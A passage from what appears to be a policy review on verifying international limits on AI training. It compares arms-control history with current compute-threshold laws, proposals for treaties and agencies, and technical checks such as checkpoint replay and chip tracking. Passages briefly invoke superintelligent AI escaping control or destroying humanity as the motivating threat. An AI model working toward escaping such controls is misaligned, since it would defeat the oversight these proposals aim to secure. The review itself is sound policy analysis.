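| Factory on its own site, but secret arming gains B 160 points | 80% | 70% | No |
| Factory beside headquarters, but A's satellites detect 60% | 60% | No inspectors needed | Yes |

The third row shows how apocalyptic rhetoric can raise or lower the access a treaty would need. If leaders believe that whoever builds a technology first will dominate the world, they will think a rival has more to gain by cheating, and they will demand more access. If they believe the technology would destroy whoever built it, cheating looks less attractive and weaker checks may be enough. In current debates about AI, Panda and McKeon find both the fear that an adversary will cross some key threshold first and the fear that a superintelligent system will escape control.

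Coe and Vaynman also conclude that a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing except compliance. However much a state stood to gain by cheating, it could keep granting inspectors more access until cheating was no longer worthwhile.

### Saddam's palaces and Britain's empty stores

By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites belonging to his Special Security Office. Inspectors had good reason to visit the office because it was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes, but it also guarded Saddam's life. The United States was meanwhile helping people who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In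 captured recordings, Saddam's officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq would otherwise have accepted full inspections and avoided the war. Their claim about inspections is well supported, but it is less certain that Iraq would have avoided the war, because a government that had spent years trying to remove Saddam might have found another reason.

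Between the world wars, Britain refused arms inspections to hide weakness rather than weapons. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without inspections, because they took years to build in the open and spies could easily spot them. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, since a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. In 1932 the British Admiralty admitted that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". Ministers feared that if France found out, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

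The INF Treaty is an example of states coming to accept inspections after refusing them. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anytime, anywhere. American officials then considered having Soviet inspectors in their own factories and decided they could not accept their own proposal. In the second round of talks they suggested monitoring a single factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their officers opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence.

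That last detail complicates the theory. The inspections had become less revealing, but the Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about how much exposure was dangerous. A state's leaders judge the most access it can tolerate, and Coe and Vaynman have to infer that limit mainly from what those leaders said and did. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, look for ways to measure the intensity of verification across agreements. Such a measure would help, but the same inspection can be harmless to one country and dangerous to another.

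Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The problem therefore arose in important cases, though fear of exposure may not have caused all of that spending.

### Telling a weapon from its civilian cousin

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) uses two properties to explain why some technologies are harder to inspect safely than others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, which depends on what the equipment looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access when distinguishability is low, and that access reveals more about the state's other military and economic activities when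 integration is high.

Vaynman and Volpe listed all 24 technologies that modern states have used as weapons or weapon platforms. They counted five of them twice because those technologies changed so much over time, which made 29 cases. They scored each case high or low on both properties, then compared the scores with treaties and negotiating records.

| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Cases | What happened |
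|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | 2 | Agreements in both, on long-range missiles and early space weapons |
| Hard to tell apart | Low | 6 | Agreements in 3, with intrusive inspections for nuclear and chemical technology |
| Easy to tell apart | High | 16 | Agreements in all 16, usually with few or no inspections; victors imposed 3 of them on defeated countries |
| Hard to tell apart | High | 5 | One agreement, on biological weapons, without verification |

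They call the last group the "dead zone". It also contains cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles and space technology since 1970. They judge that 23 of the 29 cases strongly support their theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral.

The best evidence comes from technologies that changed groups, because we can compare the same technology before and after the change. In 1964 the Soviet Union launched satellites and tested missiles with the same rockets from the same pads, and talks on freezing missile numbers failed over inspections. By the early 1970s missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and needed different launch sites. The superpowers could then agree to limit missiles without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit better reconnaissance satellites for this agreement, and both changes probably helped.

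A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. During talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that it was not a weapon but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might solve such problems in principle, but would expose too much about American satellites.

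Nuclear plants are also hard to judge by appearance, but they are isolated from most other industry, so inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants. They accepted inspections anyway, partly to show Moscow that they were not building a bomb.

Vaynman and Volpe's sorting of cases has a weakness. They give chemical technology and modern biotechnology identical scores because both have military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart, are little used by armed forces, and are widely used in industry. Yet they put chemical weapons, which have a treaty with intrusive inspections, in the more hopeful group and biological weapons in the dead zone. Their reason is that chemical weapons had a minor military role, but so did biological weapons. If chemical technology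 belongs in the dead zone, then one technology there has had a verified treaty, although that treaty limits inspections in ways the chemical industry demanded to protect trade secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and expect efforts to control it to meet "insurmountable challenges". They argue that only the code would show whether a system was military, and that governments will not reveal code that rivals could use to understand their weapons and products. But AI was not among the cases they studied. They left out technologies that only support other weapons, and they describe AI as mainly that kind of technology. They also ask whether inspectors could tell military AI from civilian AI, but a limit on the size of training runs would apply to both, so inspectors would not need to make that distinction. The consultants of 1946 took the same approach when they proposed treating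 any uranium mine outside the international authority as a violation.

A blanket rule of this kind makes violations easier to detect but also rules out civilian uses. Coe and Vaynman observe that the great powers between the wars could have made land forces easier to limit by banning all motor vehicles, if they had been willing to give up civilian cars. Even with a blanket rule, data centres would still be full of secrets that inspections could expose.

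Vaynman and Volpe suggest making rules about how states use AI rather than what they build. They admit that other states could then respond only after the damage was done. Responding late may be acceptable for many military uses, but it would be no help against a system that could end civilisation.

### Declaring large training runs

Daley applies both theories to a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute, and could carry it out only under monitoring. National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access to a site if it found a discrepancy.

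The agreement would give each government warning of the other's training runs without setting any limits. Daley assumes that both governments would rather avoid surprises than keep their own runs secret. He thinks this is plausible if neither expects a small lead to last. If a lead in AI could bring permanent dominance, the leading country would have little reason to join.

In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a declaration rule can work with weaker checks than a cap, because a country that may train as large a model as it likes has less reason to do so in secret. A large training cluster is easy to find, since it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of power and cooling. But the same cluster may also run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A monitor checking the size of a training run could learn how quickly the country can assemble computing power, where its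 bottlenecks are, and how its best laboratory organises its work. Daley therefore places AI training somewhere between missile silos, which are easy to check, and biotechnology, which is not.

His main claim is that solving one verification problem can worsen another. A government that fears spying hands over less data, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country then use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which revive the fear of spying. AI makes both problems harder to manage. Better software could be used to find an undeclared run in the records, but also to deduce a laboratory's schedule from routine reports on its chips. Since a rival can store the records, a government would have to guess what future software might extract from them.

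The test-ban talks come closest to a historical example of the danger Daley describes. Research on muffled explosions made American officials want more inspections, and Khrushchev already feared that inspectors would be spies. The danger is real but avoidable. The missile factory sensor of the 1980s made inspections less revealing while keeping the necessary chance of detection.

### Showing less, testing together and starting small

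Under managed access, inspectors may enter a sensitive site, but the host controls what they see. Negotiators have arranged this in many ways. After the Korean War, inspectors could count weapons only at named ports of entry. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe restricted when and where inspectors could go, and New START let the host cover its warheads. But confidence in such arrangements is fragile. American and British specialists rehearsed the monitored dismantling of a warhead in 2010 and 2011, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports how easily confidence was disrupted during the exercise.

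For AI, Daley wants stricter protection than a promise that inspectors will ignore unrelated secrets. Daley says the designers of each monitoring tool should measure what it reveals besides compliance, including what a rival could learn by combining the answers to many questions. They should also limit how long anyone keeps the data and let the inspected country check how the monitors used it. Lawfare, a website on law and security, describes cryptographic methods that let one party prove the result of a calculation on private data without showing the data. If these methods worked on a whole training cluster, they would make violations easier to detect while revealing very little else. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six narrow tasks, but Daley notes that nobody has shown this would work for a whole system against a hostile state.

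Rivals could also build the tools together. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the test-ban treaty's sensor network. The United States and the Soviet Union held two Joint Verification Experiments, the first of them at the Nevada Test Site. Joint work lets each side find out for itself what a tool reveals, and makes honest mistakes, such as the Air Force's inflated count of Soviet earthquakes, harder to sustain. Daley thinks two decades is too long for AI and proposes short rounds of testing, at first perhaps separately in each country. Panda and McKeon advise experts to prepare the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely, and propose an exchange between verification specialists.

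Another reply is to begin with weak checks and strengthen them over time, as the superpowers and the IAEA did. This approach suits a declaration rule, which requires little at first. But the superpowers took 15 years to move from satellite surveillance to monitors at factory gates, and the IAEA gained wider powers only after it had missed Iraq's secret programme. An AI developer may need only months for a training run and can then copy the model. A first system that detects a violation only after that "provides information, not a warning", Daley writes.

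### How much of the problem is political

Panda and McKeon, who both come from nuclear policy, think the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, both domestic and international, and expect the same for AI. The Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group, instead credits nuclear agreements largely to technology, arguing that rivals could not trust each other's promises until they had the means to check them.

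The missile agreements of the 1970s depended on satellites, which supports the campaign group. But the test-ban talks support Panda and McKeon, because no instrument could settle whether the governments should accept three inspections or seven. Better tools can raise the chance of detection or reduce the secrets an inspection exposes. Politicians still have to decide what chance of detection and how much secrecy are enough, and opponents of a treaty can always demand a higher standard.

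Panda and McKeon also see verification as a way to curb worst-case planning. A government that knows little about its rival tends to prepare for the worst, which is expensive and frightens the rival. Evidence that the rival is doing less than feared can break this cycle. But a policy that has gained other supporters can continue even after the estimate behind it is corrected. Kennedy's government carried on with its missile programme after satellite photographs had disproved the missile gap.

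Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that no meaningful agreement is possible, however good the inspections, because the United States wants to preserve the existing international order and its adversaries want to upset it. This goes too far, because the Soviet Union also wanted to change the world and still signed the INF Treaty. It also conflicts with Coe and Vaynman's argument that even bitter enemies can save money by agreeing not to arm, though that argument assumes that each side prefers a deal to a race. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, therefore asks whether adversaries will negotiate at all before asking how to enforce an agreement. Daley accepts the same limit on his own proposal, writing that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists".

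## Proposed limits on AI training and computing power

Daley's agreement would require the United States and China to declare their large training runs but would not limit them. Other proposals would limit the size of training runs, the number or location of chips, who may train large models, the pace of development, or some combination of these.

All four proposals have a nuclear precedent. The superpowers capped the size of underground tests in the 1970s, the IAEA tracks fissile material, and the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have let only an international body run dangerous plants. The closest precedent for a limit on pace is the pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958. In 2023 Elon Musk and others called for a six-month pause in AI development, and Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested that developers could agree on a maximum annual rate of improvement.

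A rule about improvement is hard to apply in advance because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it exists. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say they would prefer to limit capabilities, but for this reason they propose limiting compute instead, which a developer can calculate before training starts.

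### Estimating training compute

Engineers use a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and nearly all of them are weights. Software splits text into tokens, which are typically short words or parts of longer ones. To process a token, the model multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a total, which takes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight.

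Training a model with 10^12 parameters on 1.67 × 10^13 tokens takes about 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 FLOP per second and achieving 40 percent of that rating in practice, performs 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. It would finish the run in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all the parameters would give a figure 18 times as high. A law that sets a compute threshold has to specify such details as which parameters count and whether later rounds of training are included in the total.

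### What current laws require

The European Union, California and New York all have laws with a compute threshold. None of them forbids a training run of any size.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks these rules up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. This power is the closest any of these laws comes to a cap, but it covers only sales in Europe, not training elsewhere.

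California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, less than 1 percent of the lowest cost estimate for a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

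These laws mostly produce information, as Daley's declarations would, but it goes to a developer's own regulators and the public rather than to a rival government. The US federal government has relied on companies to restrain themselves. In September 2026, President Trump and a group of AI executives reached an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

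### An IAEA for AI

OpenAI's 2023 proposal also called for an international agency like the IAEA that would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or compute and could restrict how developers used the results.

*The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), an essay by the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison, proposes that the American and Chinese presidents first discuss the dangers privately, advised by scientists from both countries. Countries with advanced AI programmes would then negotiate a framework and an agency comparable to the IAEA. Kissinger and Allison wanted to start with the United States and China because only those two could train the most advanced models at the time. The United States and the Soviet Union had similarly shared an interest in keeping the bomb from other countries.

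They rejected a ban on AI, a six-month pause and control by a global body, arguing that each would require leading states to give up sovereignty. No great power, they wrote, had ever forgone a technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. That is a fair warning about total bans, but it applies less to partial limits. In 1972 both superpowers restricted their missile defences, although each had reason to fear the other's.

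In November 2026 Guterres, who had also proposed an IAEA for AI, asked governments at a summit in Barbados to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that they could begin with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. The next day he told the Security Council that states needed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which people trust because governments hold the makers to account. His model in that speech was therefore closer to the safety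 regulation of nuclear power than to nuclear arms control. The framework, as he has described it, would not cap compute.

Many governments at the Barbados summit wanted more computing power and proposed regional pools of chips so that poorer countries could have a basic supply. Countries without nuclear weapons made a similar demand in the 1960s, and the NPT promised them help with nuclear energy in return for inspections. An AI agency might also have to offer chips in return for inspections, which would spread the hardware that other proposals try to restrict.

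Such an agency would need almost every state to join to match the IAEA's reach, and it would achieve little without the United States and China. If it followed the IAEA's procedure, it would report violators to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto. It could announce that one of them had broken the rules, but other governments would have to decide how to respond. Stewart, a critic whom Hatz cites, also objects that AI, unlike nuclear technology, is digital and difficult to detect.

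### Chips for Peace and an adapted NPT

Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953 offered to share civilian nuclear technology under international supervision. In 2024, the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe adapted the idea as "Chips for Peace". According to Hatz, participating states would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits widely, and denying essential inputs such as chips to states that did not join.

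O'Keefe's plan is close to the NPT's bargain but improves on it by requiring members to regulate their own developers, whereas the NPT leaves the nuclear powers' own weapons programmes uninspected. The plan also needs fewer countries to sign at the start than an IAEA for AI would, because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips and a small group of countries could restrict the supply. A country that refused to join would lose access to chips, and members could presumably also cut off one that broke its promises.

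Critics object that a club would let the technologically advanced states decide who could build frontier AI and leave the rest dependent on them. Many countries make the same complaint about the NPT. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They do not expect a similar agreement on AI until the major powers share an understanding of what would make AI rivalry stable.

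China is the difficult case for Chips for Peace. If China joined, the two leading AI powers could restrict chips to everyone else, as the superpowers restricted nuclear technology. If it stayed out, the plan would amount to a Western embargo on China with a promise of benefits for other countries. The United States already limits exports of advanced chips to China, and tightened the limits just before a summit between the two presidents in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Chinese leaders might see the plan much as Soviet leaders saw Baruch's, as an arrangement that preserved an American lead.

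### An international monopoly

The most direct descendants of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would reserve the largest training runs for a single international laboratory. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, describes three:

- Miotti and Wasil would let only a "Multinational AGI Consortium" train models with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Bilge would give a "Joint AI Safety Laboratory" everything above 10^23 FLOP, and has also proposed a limit of 2.5 × 10^25.
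- Cass-Beggs and colleagues would use levels of risk instead of FLOP. A joint laboratory would handle models above a "tolerable" level, and nobody could develop those above an "unacceptable" one until adequate safety methods existed.

A monopoly has the same advantage as in 1946, because any large training run outside the joint laboratory would be a violation, whatever its purpose. But the laboratory would be harder to protect than the Atomic Development Authority's plants. The planners of 1946 counted on a government needing a long time to build a useful number of bombs after seizing a plant, whereas a government that seized the laboratory's computers could run finished models at once.

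The campaign group ControlAI nevertheless thinks the Baruch Plan is worth revisiting. Its *Cold War to Code War* (2024) attributes the plan's failure to states' reluctance to give up sovereignty. It suggests building trust first through shared technical standards and outside audits, as the SALT agreements of the 1970s did before deeper cuts, and having the new organisation fund beneficial uses of AI. The gradual approach makes sense, but ControlAI also calls the power that states would surrender "largely symbolic". The talks of 1946 suggest otherwise, since neither the American nor the Soviet government wanted to do without the bomb. Governments that expect AI to bring military or economic power would have similar reasons to refuse.

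*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft, would impose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. It borrows from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. A longer 2025 draft details what such a moratorium might require.

### A treaty against superintelligence

The longer draft is by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California. They expect that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably cause human extinction, and want to prevent anyone from building one until researchers know how to make it safe, which may take decades. They modelled their preamble on the NPT's, which refers to the devastation that nuclear war would bring "upon all mankind", and in it they warn of "the deaths of all people".

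They define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the treaty would presume that anyone who broke its limits without authorisation was trying to build one. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan treated unauthorised uranium mines in the same way. The main limits are these:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
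- Nobody may add more than 10^23 FLOP of further training to an existing model, including one that predates the treaty.
- A developer who wants to use more than 10^22 FLOP must report the run beforehand, show inspectors the code and data, and use only approved methods. An American and a Chinese inspector must both give written permission at the site.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without asking.

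People could keep using existing models, and the treaty's technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

The treaty would also require any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which are widely used for AI, to be kept in a declared and monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all larger clusters, though the owners could keep them. By MIRI's calculation, 16 H100s at half their peak speed would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an unregistered cluster of that size could therefore train a small model unnoticed but would struggle to train a forbidden one.

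The training limit is far below today's frontier. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP. The draft cites the naval treaty of 1922, which made countries scrap existing battleships, as a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have. The table below compares the thresholds in the laws and proposals and shows how long the example cluster of 100,000 chips would take to reach each one.

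| Training compute | What happens above it | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI: inspectors must approve the run | 4 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP | MIRI: ban on further training of existing models; Bilge: joint laboratory only | 42 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI: ban on new models; Miotti and Wasil: international consortium only | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU: testing, risk reduction and incident reports | 3 days |
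| 10^26 FLOP | California and New York: published safety plans and incident reports | 29 days |

The strictest rules start at the lowest thresholds. A company that has to publish a safety plan under California's rules would have trained a model with 100 times the computing power that MIRI's limit allows.

A cap on compute alone would not be enough, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations each year. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that advances general AI, though they admit that such bans are "normally a bad idea". They think the ban could be narrow, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work. The consultants of 1946 had rejected a similar ban on atomic research. MIRI's ban would allow specialised applications but forbid much of the work AI researchers now do.

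#### Who decides, and what happens to violators

The United States and China would form the treaty's Executive Council, which could later admit others. Both would have to agree to its decisions, and either could veto those of the technical body. Scher and colleagues estimate that stopping alone would gain the United States only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A halt by the two countries without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years. Scher and colleagues expect most other states to join under pressure from the United States and China, and the treaty would deny chips to those that didn't. Taiwan could take part without signing, just as it already accepts IAEA inspections without being a party to the NPT.

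A state accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, require the state to surrender hardware, or call for sanctions. If these failed, any member could take "Protective Actions" against a project to build superintelligence, including cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes. The target could be a member or an outsider. The attacker would have to state its purpose and stop once the threat was gone, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

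The draft cites, among other precedents, the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Both show that states will attack a programme they fear, but the bombing also ended most inspections. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that precedents prove only that a measure is possible, not that it will work.

Enforcement is weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because each could veto the council's condemnation. A member could attack without the council's permission, but a promise not to retaliate would be worth little if American missiles hit a Chinese data centre. Henry Wallace raised much the same objection to Baruch's veto clause.

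Scher and colleagues concede that a system for tracking chips and researchers could help authoritarian governments, but they think the present course is worse because a handful of people could end up controlling a superintelligence. They also argue against waiting for clearer signs of danger, because a dangerous model might already exist by then, and governments would have to control its use as well as further training. They admit that leaving chips in place would give a cheating country a short breakout time. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might lengthen it to a decade or more, but would also end the safe uses that the treaty tries to protect.

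Scher and colleagues propose such a demanding treaty because they fear human extinction. The NPT can count as a success even though a few more countries got the bomb. But they believe that one superintelligence anywhere would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so their treaty has to prevent even one from being built. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify the measures. Someone who accepts that figure may still doubt that governments could run such a system for decades, and Scher and colleagues say that the political will does not yet exist.

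### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from a different fear, that one country will build superintelligence first and dominate the rest. They expect rivals to prevent this by sabotaging the project or threatening to. They call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, under which neither nuclear superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. The rest of their strategy would strengthen American competitiveness and keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors.

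MAIM does not require a treaty. A state that tried to build superintelligence would face covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or, at worst, physical attacks on its data centres or power supply. If every leading state expected this, none would try to build it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats MAIM as an alternative to racing because the threats would slow both sides.

MAIM resembles mutual assured destruction less than its name suggests. Mutual assured destruction deters a country from using weapons it already has, by threatening retaliation, whereas MAIM would deter a country from finishing a technology, by threatening to attack first. That is closer to the American idea in 1963 of striking China's nuclear programme, or to the bombing of Iran. MAIM also needs a clear line that states must not cross. A missile launch is unmistakable, but rivals could disagree about whether a large training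 run was a bid for superintelligence or work on a better commercial product.

*Against racing to AGI* warns of two dangers. Any attack could escalate into a wider war. If developers also learned to protect their projects against cyberattacks and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only remaining threat, which would make the standoff much less stable. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney separates the argument into claims that need to be tested individually. For example, states may fear a rival's superintelligence but be unwilling to bomb its data centres.

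In reply to such critics, Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into permanent dominance. They want measures that would make the temptation to sabotage less dangerous, since they think states will feel it whether or not anyone recommends sabotage. This is a reasonable argument for preparing for sabotage but a weaker one for relying on it, because a state that expected an attack might hide its project or hurry to finish it. MIRI's treaty would also ultimately rest on the threat of attack, but states would at least have agreed beforehand on what was forbidden.

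### What the United States and China have agreed

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term AI, while the Chinese government calls them an AI dialogue. The summit produced no major breakthroughs (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). President Xi had urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, but Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026).

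Before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US hoped to set up a channel for warnings about risks and to compare methods of testing models, according to Phoenix's Chinese-language report *Bessent: US to Focus on “Superintelligence” in Talks with China* (2026). BigGo Finance reported that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

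None of these steps limits training runs or chips. The incident channel resembles the teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments agreed to set up a few weeks before the test-ban treaty of 1963. But by then they had been negotiating over tests for almost five years, while the United States and China have announced no talks on limiting training. MIRI's plan would also begin with openness and confidence-building and add limits later, so the new dialogue could serve as its first stage. The dialogue could equally serve two governments that want to warn each other of accidents but keep competing.

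## How a limit on computing power could be checked

Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody in either country may use more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model, and that companies must declare their large clusters and what they use them for. An inspector who visited one of these clusters would see rows of identical machines, but could not tell by looking at them how large a training run they were doing. A run that broke the limit might also have ended months earlier.

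In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check past training runs from stored records. Chips would log samples of their work, such as the weights of the model they were training. The developer would keep records of each run, and inspectors would repeat parts of it to see whether they got the same result. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could build a secret stock. Other researchers had already suggested repeating parts of a run to prove that a developer had trained a model, and Shavit applied the idea to rules on large-scale AI.

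Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, combine these ideas with others in a design with six layers of evidence. It is meant for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Five thousand chips could perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in three months, so a cap of 10^25 FLOP is near the lowest limit the design could check, and MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 would be too low.

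### Repeating part of a training run

Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. To test a declared run, an inspector takes one checkpoint, trains it on the data the developer says came next, and compares the result with the following checkpoint.

Inspectors need to repeat only a small part of the run. As with the plutonium cans, if the developer has falsified one segment in ten, checking 29 segments chosen at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding a false one. In a run of 1,000 segments, repeating 29 takes about 3 percent of the original computing. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, 1,000 chips could repeat them in about eight days.

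The developer would not want to hand over its code and data to inspectors, so Baker and colleagues suggest a "trusted cluster" that both sides guard. The inspectors supply and secure the computers, while the host controls the building's exits and connections and lets out only a short result.

A match is good evidence but not proof, since a developer might construct a false record that passes the test. Later work tested some defences in limited experiments, such as requiring the developer to train on its data in a random order and checking whether each checkpoint has "memorised" the most recent training data. A random order is impossible when a model generates its own training data as it learns, which often happens in post-training. Even an honest repeat of the training can give slightly different results, because rounding errors depend on the order in which chips add numbers.

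Repeating segments also tests only the runs that the developer has declared. To find out whether the chips did anything else, inspectors have to account for the chips' time. For example, a site with 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, supplies 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. The company might declare one run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the cap.

If the chips worked at 35 percent of their peak, the run took 7.1 million chip-hours, which leaves almost none unaccounted for. If they worked at 50 percent, it took only 5 million, and the remaining 2.2 million could have supplied another 4 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to take the same model over the cap. Inspectors therefore need a good estimate of the chips' efficiency. If they assume high efficiency as a precaution, an honest company with slow software will look guilty. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such companies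 run their chips more efficiently, though they recognise that this would transfer technology to a rival.

### From the factory to the register

Inspectors can account for a chip's use only if they know the chip exists. Tracking new chips looks feasible because few companies make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. A register would then record its owner and location, and inspectors could check a random sample of entries.

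Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today. They propose halting production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor. But they assess only whether this is technically possible and leave out legal, commercial and political objections. China is unlikely to welcome inspectors in its chip factories while the United States is trying to hold back China's chip industry.

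Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. It has located only 15 percent of the total in specific buildings. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and relied on public sources, so governments that could demand sales records should do better. But some owners will have no honest records. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

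Smuggling has made American legislators interested in tracking chips even without a treaty. The proposed Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion. One option is for a chip to answer signals from servers at known locations. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. The method works only if the reply comes from that chip.

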